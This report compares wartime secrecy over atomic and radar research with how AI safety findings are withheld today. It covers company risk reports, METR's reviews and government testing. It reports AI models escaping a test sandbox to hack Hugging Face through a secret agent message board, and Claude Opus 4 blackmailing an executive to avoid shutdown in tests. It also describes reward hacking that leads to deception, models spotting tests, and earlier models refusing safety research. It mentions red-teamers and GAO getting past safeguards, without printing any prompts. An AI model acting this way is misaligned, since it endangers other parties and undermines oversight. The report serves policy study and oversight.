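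Colossus also had a civilian use, and people were building computers all over the world by the 1950s, but British officials kept it secret because they thought the codebreaking still mattered. The delay in releasing the plutonium results is harder to explain by national security. Health researchers wanted the results, and the Argonne directors saw no danger to the country in publishing them, but the release took more than twenty years because the officials who controlled the papers thought publication could harm the commission.

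Ten cases are too few to test any of this properly, and all of them are already uncovered or famous. Historians write about scandals but not about the thousands of ordinary papers that went through review, so long delays may look more common than they were. On the other hand, the table can't include findings that are still completely secret. In late 1993, for example, government auditors knew of thirteen times that agencies had deliberately released radiation into the environment, but the Defense and Energy Departments found far more when they searched their files again.

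## Which AI safety findings are withheld today, and by whom?

The American government paid for nearly all the radar and atomic research that it later declassified, whereas most AI safety findings belong to the private companies that build the most capable AI models. Their staff study how these models fail, what harm they could do and how to prevent it. The findings include test results, training methods, studies of a model's inner workings and reports of accidents.

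As of late 2026, no government is publicly known to have classified an AI safety finding. Secret cases could still exist, because an official who classifies a finding may also classify the decision to do so, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Haywood's memorandum in 1947. Companies do most of the known withholding, to protect trade secrets and prevent misuse. Outside researchers also choose to leave some things out.

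### What American officials can classify

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the current rules for classifying information. President Barack Obama signed it on 29 December 2009, and it was still in force in December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It lets the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other designated officials classify information if they expect its disclosure to damage national security.

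According to The IT Law Wiki's summary, the information must also be "owned by, produced by, or under the control of the federal government" and fall into one of several categories. These include scientific matters related to national security, weapons of mass destruction, and weaknesses in systems that national security depends on. Many AI safety findings would fit at least one category.

Ownership is therefore the main limit. An official can use the order to classify the result of a test on a new model if a government laboratory, or a contractor it hired, ran the test, but not if a company ran it with its own staff and money, however dangerous the result is.

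The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of the law or prevent embarrassment. It also forbids them to classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. Under these rules, the commission could not have kept the plutonium papers secret for the reasons its staff gave in 1947. An official today could still hide a forbidden reason by citing a permitted one.

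Classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, unless an agency has an exemption for them. An AI evaluation classified in 2026 would normally become public by 31 December 2051. It could come out earlier, since officials are supposed to set a shorter period where they can. Congress and the President can also release information, and anyone in the United States can ask the agency that classified a record to review it.

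None of this applies to Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that Congress created in 1946. Restricted Data has no automatic release date, and information can qualify even if the government does not own it. A company's own tests of an AI model are therefore more likely to produce legally secret information about nuclear weapons than about any other subject.

### Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons

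Anthropic needed help to find out whether its Claude models could assist someone in building a nuclear weapon. Most of a company's staff have no access to weapons secrets, so they cannot reliably tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A transcript with a correct answer may itself contain Restricted Data. In a statement quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), Anthropic called such risks challenging to evaluate for "a private company acting alone".

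Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), by August 2025 they had worked for more than a year on how to use Claude safely in top secret environments. They had also red-teamed Claude, with experts attacking the model to find its weaknesses.

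That August they announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how they built it. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous. The developers generated more than 300 artificial prompts to test the classifier without using real users' conversations. The agency's experts then checked the classifier's judgments and helped refine it.

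The classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary testing, which would mean about a dozen errors if that figure covers 300 prompts. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier was already checking conversations with Claude and that early results were good. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

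The 96 percent figure is hard to interpret in practice, because dangerous conversations are presumably much rarer among real users than in a test. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every dangerous conversation. FedScoop notes that the system can flag harmless conversations, although Anthropic's early results suggest this has not been a serious problem.

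These figures measure the filter's performance, and an outsider can't use them to work out how much knowledge Claude has about building a weapon. The extent of that knowledge is the more dangerous finding and the one officials would be most likely to classify. If the red-teaming assessed it in detail, the results may well be secret already, but neither Anthropic nor the NNSA appears to have said so.

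The NNSA also faced the problem Norris Bradbury had seen with the Pennsylvania physicists' book, where making a specific correction would reveal information. When the agency's experts corrected the classifier, they showed Anthropic which questions they considered dangerous. Correcting Claude's technical answers would have revealed much more, which may be one reason the published part of the work was about the classifier.

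### Government testers and private models

Two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), regularly test companies' models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Both publish some of their results. AISI works under British secrecy rules, so the American order does not govern what it can publish.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two bodies attacked Claude's defences. Anthropic gave their testers direct access to the scores its classifiers give a conversation. A tester could change a request, see whether the score fell and try again, instead of guessing why an attack had failed. During critical phases, Anthropic and the testers were in daily contact.

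A full record of successful attacks would greatly help anyone who wanted to misuse Claude, at least until Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses. Testers therefore have good reason to tell the company first and the public later, in less detail. The drawback is that outsiders then depend on the company or the institute to decide when the danger has passed.

Some of what the institutes find becomes public only in a company's own documents. For example, Anthropic wrote in a 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 that earlier models had sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the British institute's tests. The new model refused much less often. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, initially objected that this improvement meant little without an analysis of its cause. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR dropped the objection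 after Anthropic privately told it the cause, which is still not public.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Donald Trump and several technology executives signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The reported terms do not include a promise to publish the auditors' findings.

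A few days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Clayton has said the force has 120 days to write a report (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*), which would make it due around the beginning of February 2027. The force will also review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other AI incidents.

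Coverage of the accord and of the force's first meeting, on 15 October, mentions no plan to classify safety findings. The next day, Clayton warned that companies and the government should be wary of foreign spies. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* that prosecutors had just accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in one of the company's offices. Fear of espionage could lead officials to favour more secrecy, but Clayton talked mainly about protecting digital infrastructure and staying ahead of other countries.

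If companies start reporting more incidents to the government, ownership will matter more. Officials could probably classify their own analysis of an incident, but the company would still own its original account and could publish it unless a contract or another law prevented that.

### System cards and redacted risk reports

Companies release most of their safety findings in system cards. A system card comes out with a new model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company chooses what to include, and readers usually cannot tell where it left something out.

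Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it makes a detailed case about how much danger its models pose and marks where it has removed text. The company said it redacted passages from its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) that would have directly increased the risk of misuse or revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

Anthropic let METR read the full text and asked it to judge the redactions publicly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers four questions:

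- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons;
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

The reviewers found the redactions fairly small. Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR thought competitors could plausibly benefit from these details, and that publishing them would do little for safety or transparency and might even harm them. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut, which readers could not have checked.

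Anthropic cut its evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. This evidence included an estimate of "effective compute", the computation a developer would have needed to get the same performance without improving its algorithms. METR recommended adding a summary of the missing evidence, the only change it asked for. Anthropic then added a note that it had shared the estimate with METR, along with some details of how Opus 4 differed from the later Opus 4.1. It kept the numbers secret with METR's agreement, although METR considered these the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

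The Responsible Reviewers of 1946 did similar work, but they had a written guide, which METR did not. Anthropic decided what to publish.

In March 2026 METR reviewed five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" for the fifth, and METR thought it should also have mentioned operational security. METR agreed that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

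### Evidence that leaves no blank space

Redacted text is only part of what a company withholds. Anthropic privately told METR a good deal that was never in the risk reports, so no redaction showed readers that it was missing.

One example concerns SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without anyone noticing. Anthropic published a score for Claude Opus 4.6 and described it as roughly the best the model could do. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered mistakes. Anyone who read only Anthropic's documents would not have known that the score was probably wrong.

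A more serious case involved Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The company argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and wrote that none of them believed it could.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the full answers were less clear. Five people had at first given other answers, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. The company followed up with them and told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question. The most sceptical answer on the form was that replacement was unlikely, with a chance below 50 percent, so someone who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same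 answer as someone who thought it was zero.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. But METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish that the risk was very low, and it expected the company to correct its description of the survey. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions this time, so counting redactions would not have revealed the problem.

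### Redactions in the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the report was 186 pages long and contained some embarrassing facts, including a gap in the company's classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

According to the same post, some weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring appear only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and the text companies use to train future models. Wartime censors worried about which people would read a document, but Anthropic also has to consider that an AI model might learn from the report how to avoid being caught.

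The public version also has a redacted incident. Claude read the full account and gave a judgment on it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is a weak substitute for an outside review, since Anthropic made Claude and the report is about the risks of Anthropic's models. The Next Web wanted an external review and pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had not used its power to request one. Anthropic gave the trust that power in its policy update of 29 April.

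METR has since reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and on automated research. METR's *Updates* page dates these reviews to 20 October and 5 November.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has sections on redactions and on how the company selects external reviewers and gives them access. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the policy requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions. This disclosure helps readers, but sometimes only a little. In one risk report, Anthropic listed an entire appendix in the table of contents as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers could not learn its subject.

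### What outside reviewers leave out

METR's reviewers see more than the public does, but they depend on the companies for access. They worked on the February report under a nondisclosure agreement that allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information from their review or veto the whole review. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

METR got better terms for a larger project in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, and none of them had the right to approve the public report. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

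Each company could still redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw at any point before approving its information for publication, and METR would not have told the public, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing bad results.

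METR held some claims back without being asked. Its staff wrote in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that they sometimes "refrained from making an unflattering claim" when they could not solidly defend it and it had little to do with their main conclusions. They also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the AI companies. They acknowledged that their need for good relationships with the companies had influenced how they designed the project and which redactions they challenged.

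A careful scientist would in any case leave out a claim he could not defend. But METR had two reasons to do so, and an outsider can't tell which was decisive. METR deserves credit for describing the problem, since researchers who withhold a finding don't have to tell anyone. Nobody can estimate how much researchers elsewhere have left unpublished.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident

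In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had not released. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so the public had little chance of learning about this model's abilities before the incident.

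OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July and added an update on 29 July. At a security conference on 5 August, it described the agents' secret message board. It published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own 91-page analysis the same day.

The company was open about its failures. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, it traced the behaviour behind the attack to May, more than two months earlier, and called it a failure of alignment as well as security, meaning that it had failed both to make the models behave as intended and to contain them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had also missed or ignored several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Atomic Energy Commission had kept less damaging facts secret for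 decades, although OpenAI had less choice because the victim was another company.

OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis is longer than OpenAI's report and explains in detail how the agents worked together. But the behaviour began in May, and the missed warnings came before the breach, so the public has only OpenAI's account of most of that period.

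OpenAI (2026) also argued in the technical report that the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. This may be true, but it is a reassuring claim from the company with the most to lose. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of a different system, which OpenAI uses to monitor agents inside the company. The two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood, found several new vulnerabilities.

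Anthropic has faced similar questions about three incidents in its own security tests. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs, but U.S. Rep. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that it had not fully explained which models and dates the runs covered (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). He also asked whether there had been other incidents, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and how one model had tried to obtain money. He requested the models' instructions and the records of their reasoning, which would help outsiders judge whether the models had misunderstood their task or knowingly gone beyond it.

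## If AI safety findings were classified, which would return to the open literature?

A company that withholds a safety finding can publish it at any time, but a classified finding stays secret until an official releases it or its classification expires. American officials already keep part of their AI testing policy secret. By 1 August 2026 the White House had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Two days later Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House and AI firms were working together on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had complained about an "ad-hoc" strategy.

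Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, asked for the records and sued to get them. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

A framework is a set of procedures rather than a finding, and officials can withhold a document from the public without classifying it. But if the rules were secret, researchers could not check whether a decision followed them, just as outside physicists could not check the Army's decisions after the war.

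### Five kinds of finding under the 1945 tests

Nobody appears to have judged AI findings by the tests that Groves's advisers wrote in 1945. The judgments below are this report's own, and officials might well decide differently.

Under the Smyth rules, a fact could be published only if it was important or scientifically interesting, and if it was also known, deducible, harmless or easy for a small group to discover. "Harmless" originally meant that a fact had no real bearing on making atomic bombs. For AI, it could mean that a finding would not help anyone build a weapon, attack a computer network or train a more capable model. An official who worried only about terrorists would drop the condition about training models and release much more.

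The small group was 15 scientists working in a college laboratory for a year. Its modern equivalent would have a university's computers and any open-weight model (one whose parameters the public can download). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones, depending on the ability. A university group could therefore usually study a model about as capable as today's best within the year. The condition is much easier to meet for AI than it was in 1945, when no outsider had any plutonium to study, although few universities could afford to train such a model.

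The Tolman Committee used Class I for immediate release, Class II for release when war seemed less likely, and Class III for secrecy until the threat had really fallen. For AI safety findings, the closest equivalent to the Class II condition is probably that the developer has fixed the weakness, or that equally capable open-weight models exist.

| Finding | Smyth rules | Tolman class | Main reason |
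|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations: whether a public model can help with an attack | Pass | I | Anyone with an account can test the model |
| Evaluations: prompts that get past safeguards | Judgment | II | Easy to discover, but just as easy to use |
| Evaluations: attack plans and correct technical answers | Fail | III | They resemble the details of a bomb's construction |
| Alignment training methods | Judgment | I or II | Some also make a model more capable |
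| Interpretability results | Mostly pass | I | University groups can study open-weight models |
| Incident reports: what happened and why | Pass | I | The history explains a risk without adding to it |
| Incident reports: weaknesses nobody has repaired | Fail | II | An attacker could use them at once |
| Safeguards: general design | Pass | I | Researchers already know the main approaches |
| Safeguards: exact settings and known gaps | Fail | II or III | Outsiders cannot see them, and attackers want them |

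The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has already released an evaluation in roughly this way. In spring 2026 its staff covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, asking two for help with a bombing and two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), all four resisted, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO published this conclusion on 18 November but withheld its prompts and methods. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO also left out the "recipes" for the attacks and did not link any plan to a particular model.

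GAO withheld more than the Smyth rules would have required. If a few investigators could find a working prompt in 12 hours, 15 scientists could certainly find one in a year, so a censor who applied the rules literally would have to release it. Smyth's separate ban on describing a bomb's construction would still cover the attack plans. But GAO had a good reason to withhold the prompts too, because the difficulty of discovering a fact is a poor measure of its danger when the fact is very easy to use. A reader in 1945 who learned how to separate uranium still needed a factory to do it, but anyone with an account can use a working prompt.

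Testers also develop methods for getting the best possible performance out of a model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that these methods can be particularly sensitive. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A numerical test of a dangerous ability has a similar drawback, because someone trying to create that ability could use the score to measure progress.

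Alignment training methods, which make a model do what people intend, can also make it perform better. Bucknall and his co-authors give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. RLHF would pass the Smyth rules today because every developer knows it, but it might well have failed them when it was new.

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a less obvious method. Models sometimes learn in training to earn rewards by cheating, and this can lead them to deception and sabotage too. Anthropic's researchers found that this happened less when they presented the cheating as acceptable during training. Few experts would have guessed this, so it was probably not deducible. But a university group could test it on an open-weight model,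 so it would probably pass. It would also be very hard to keep secret, because it can be explained in a sentence.

Most interpretability results, which explain what happens inside a model, would return to the open literature as basic science. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers suppressed the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with noticing that it was being tested, and the model misbehaved more often. Evaluators can learn from this that good test results may be misleading, and it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit. A result that located the parts responsible for refusing dangerous requests would be harder to release, because anyone with an open-weight model could try to switch those parts off.

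Nobody can deduce a past AI incident from theory or rediscover it in a laboratory, so a report of one would be released only if reviewers judged it harmless, like the administrative history in the Smyth Report. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing databases of AI incidents depend on news articles, and that data on unpublished incidents may be crucial for estimating risk. A reviewer could remove the details of an unrepaired weakness and release the rest of the report. The greater danger is probably that officials would withhold the whole report to avoid embarrassment, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its plutonium papers.

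The general principle of a safeguard would return to the open literature without the details, much as the Smyth Report in 1945 explained the principle of gaseous diffusion but not how to make the barriers. A developer can safely publish that it uses one AI system to monitor another, but the monitor's settings and blind spots would help an attacker, at least until the developer changed them.

All these judgments depend on what outsiders could discover, and experts can be badly wrong about that. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives two examples. Only two people had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the six years before news of fission arrived, but Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer then each thought of it within about a week. During the war, American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium. Small teams later made them work with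 fairly minor changes, and the centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. An official in 1945 would probably have thought it harmless to release a report on the failed centrifuges.

### The case for publishing alignment methods

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments should keep their most capable AI systems secret and publish their methods for controlling them. It assumes that governments will soon take over much of the development of advanced AI. If the United States found a better way to detect deceptive answers and classified it, other countries would go on using less safe methods, and the risk that one of them lost control of an AI system would stay the same. Publishing it would make everyone's systems safer while the United States kept its lead in capability.

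The essay therefore proposes that governments publish training code, tests and the results of attacks on their own models, and disclose alignment failures. An independent authority would decide which methods counted as alignment. The essay concedes that agencies would not do this voluntarily, so legislatures would have to require it.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that alignment methods give no advantage over other countries. CNAS concludes nearly the opposite. Until now, armed forces have mostly limited their use of AI because models were not capable enough, but as models improve, the main obstacle will be a lack of trust. CNAS expects the "decisive edge" to go to whoever can rely on the systems they deploy. An army that could trust an AI system to plan an operation without supervision would have an advantage over one that could not, even if their models were equally capable.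 An official who accepted this would see a good alignment method as a military secret.

The essay also acknowledges that some methods improve both safety and capability. It proposes removing the details that help capability and accepting a small downside when that is impossible. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim that publication has no downside. It also brings back the problem Smyth's censors faced, since outsiders may work out the missing part from what remains.

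In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. This is a better precedent for the essay's proposal than the Smyth Report. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. American officials evidently saw a rival's safety as a benefit to themselves. The precedent is weaker for a method built into a model's training, because nobody can hand that over as a separate device.

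So the essay is too confident about what a country would lose by publishing a method, but its conclusion may still be right. The country could lose some military advantage and gain more from the lower risk of an accident elsewhere. Whether the gain exceeds the loss would depend on the method, and the essay gives no way to measure either.

### Topics that rivals could share

Bucknall and his co-authors asked which kinds of safety research competing countries could work on together. They considered the risks that cooperation might advance dangerous abilities generally, help a rival more than one's own country, expose secrets about other technology, or let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

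They judged two areas easiest to share. The first was verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Such a check need not reveal anything beyond the claim itself. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The second was shared protocols, such as safety standards and a common definition of an AI incident, because these mostly record what everyone already knows.

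It was harder to decide which evaluations to release. Tests for false or biased answers carried little risk, but a test of a model's ability to attack computer networks might reveal how a country's own networks worked. This roughly matches the results under the 1945 criteria, although the questions are different. A government might safely show a rival government a prompt that got past a safeguard, since both want to stop criminals from using it, but publishing the prompt would give it to the criminals too. Publishing a paper on backdoors is different, because reading it is not enough to let someone plant one.

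The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, carries the idea further. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei, though they spoke for themselves and not for their employers. The document calls some safety research an area of "mutual interest", much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing. The examples include risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer has to act. Casper and Mindermann also include certain risk evaluations, citing Bucknall and his co-authors, who had ranked evaluations among the harder areas. The two documents agree only if "certain" excludes tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

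The Consensus is good evidence that experts from competing companies and countries can agree on a list of research topics. It is much weaker evidence about what their governments would release, because it sets aside sensitive intellectual property and its contributors had no authority to declassify anything.

### Research that models can read

Another LessWrong essay, *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous*, objects to publication because developers train models on internet text, which includes papers about how earlier models misbehaved and how researchers caught them. A later model could learn from these papers what evaluators look for and avoid showing it. The essay compares this to a model that scores artificially well because its training data included the test questions. Wartime censors had to consider only human readers, because plutonium behaved the same whether or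 not anyone had published its properties.

As evidence, the essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model did so in 6.5 percent of cases when it concluded it was being tested and 55.1 percent when it concluded the situation was real. These figures show that its behaviour depended on whether it thought it was in a test, but not that it had learned to recognise tests from published research.

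CNAS links models' growing tendency to recognize tests to another cause, the increasing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. On some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. If CNAS is right, models might become better at spotting tests even if researchers stopped publishing.

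However, CNAS also reports evidence that training a model on stories about hostile AI, or even on researchers' discussions of misalignment, can make it more likely to misbehave. It recommends filtering such text out of the training data but warns developers not to rely on this alone. Filtering is a much narrower remedy than classification because people could still read the research. But every developer would have to do it, and nobody can recall a paper once copies have spread.

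The objection is strongest for exact test questions and detection methods, which lose their value once a model has been exposed to them. Researchers could share these privately, much as OSRD restricted its summary reports to authorised readers. The objection is much weaker for findings such as a safeguard's failure rate, because exposure to that figure gives a model little advantage.

### Earlier comparisons with the bomb

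Writers on AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that make this comparison and sorts them into four areas: the early development of a technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The release of secret research is not a separate area.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based on a research fellowship, appears to be the only work that discusses the Smyth Report in connection with AI. It quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who thought the Soviet Union used the report as a guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems and a textbook for thousands of new engineers. Gordin judged that Groves's critics were "more right than wrong" about what the report revealed.

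The essay is mainly about spies and does not consider which AI findings a government should release. It argues that spies can pass on simple, abstract ideas most easily, which suggests that a safety method anyone can state in a sentence would not stay secret for long. It also raises the concern that secrecy would leave people with a poorer understanding of AI systems. If safety turns out to depend on interpretability, secrecy could be a major barrier to safety.

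The essay also quotes Wellerstein's warning that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast". This is true of the diffusion barriers and the plutonium papers, but most of the radar research was in print within eight years. Controls seem to last longest where an agency still has its own reason to keep them.

Nobody seems to have compared AI safety research with the Radiation Laboratory Series, although radar is in some ways the closer comparison. Like AI, radar had many commercial uses and a large industry that already knew much of the technology.

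### What was different in 1945

The end of the war gave officials a natural date to start releasing research, but competition over AI has no obvious end. Ord notes that the world is not on the brink of total war and that companies may take the place of national programmes, and he hopes these differences will prevent a similar arms race. If he is right, officials have less reason to classify findings. But if they did classify them for fear of a rival country, that fear could last indefinitely, and the Tolman Committee's Class II would then hardly differ from Class III.

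Hiroshima also revealed the most important secret, that a bomb could work. Public AI models reveal even more, because anyone can test what they can do. In this respect, the case for releasing AI findings is stronger than it was for the bomb. This does not apply to models that developers have not released. Outsiders learned how well OpenAI's unreleased model could hack only because the model broke into another company's systems.

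The government owned, or at least had paid for, the wartime research. It does not own most AI safety findings, so the current executive order does not let officials classify them. Officials would control a larger share if the government took over more of the research, but an agency might not publish the findings it owns. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an undated repost of a news story, says that the Commerce Department's testing centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, has stopped publishing its research.

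In 1945 tens of thousands of people had left the bomb project or soon would, and Groves needed to tell them what they could say. A mass departure like that is unlikely in AI, but researchers change employers often, and some already talk to reporters. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios story based on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that hid their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them. Officials who wanted to control such accounts would have much the same motive as Stimson and Groves.

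The end of the war also gave radar researchers time to write the series, because their projects had stopped. AI researchers usually go straight from one model to the next, so hundreds of them may never be free at the same time to record what they have learned.

### What a two-year delay would mean

The first radar volumes appeared about two years after the war, and engineers still found them new and useful. Two years is much longer in AI. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), estimated that it doubles roughly every four months. If it doubles every d months, a delay of 24 months multiplies it by

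2^(24/d)

If d = 4, the length of task the best model can complete doubles six times while a finding is classified, which is a factor of 64. If the best model could complete a one-hour task when officials classified the finding, the best model when they released it could complete a 64-hour task, or more than a week and a half of full-time work. If the starting length were 16 hours, it would reach 1,024 hours, about half a working year.

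The factor depends heavily on the estimated doubling time. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, which gives a factor of about 50 over two years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019, which give factors of about 300 and 13. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the trend is continuing. A model that can complete tasks 64 times as long is also not necessarily 64 times as dangerous or useful.

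Even a factor of 13 would change the value of a release. After two years, an evaluation of one model would mostly be of historical interest, and publishing it would probably do little harm. An alignment method might still work, but developers would have built several generations of models without it. A plan for a biological weapon would still be as dangerous as before. A single waiting period for all AI findings would therefore be too long for methods and too short for weapon plans.

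### Arranging a release in advance

A release modeled on the Radiation Laboratory Series would require a right to publish, which the government could secure only at the start. A contract for secret testing could require the agency and the company to prepare a public version together, and could specify which passages each may remove. It would also have to set a publication date, probably within months for alignment and interpretability research, because models are changing so fast.

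A single committee would need a member from every agency that could object, as the radar committee had members from the armed services. The committee could approve outlines before anyone wrote the chapters. This should work fairly well for interpretability and alignment, where a topic is usually safe or unsafe as a whole. It would work less well for evaluations. An outline would not show whether a chapter contained a dangerous prompt, so someone would have to check the text closely.

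Paying the authors might be the hardest part. Many of the radar authors had to finish their chapters unpaid after their wartime projects ended. An AI programme would have to take researchers off current work, which their managers would resist, or give the writing to people who had not done the research. It would also need a restricted edition with the details the committee removed, so that approved outsiders could check the public version against it.

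Companies might agree to some of this if the committee protected their trade secrets. They could also prove certain claims without publishing the evidence. CNAS describes cryptographic methods that would let a developer show how it had trained a model while keeping the training data private, although engineers still have to adapt these methods to the properties that matter most for trust. Wartime censors had no such methods, so they could only approve a fact for publication or remove it.

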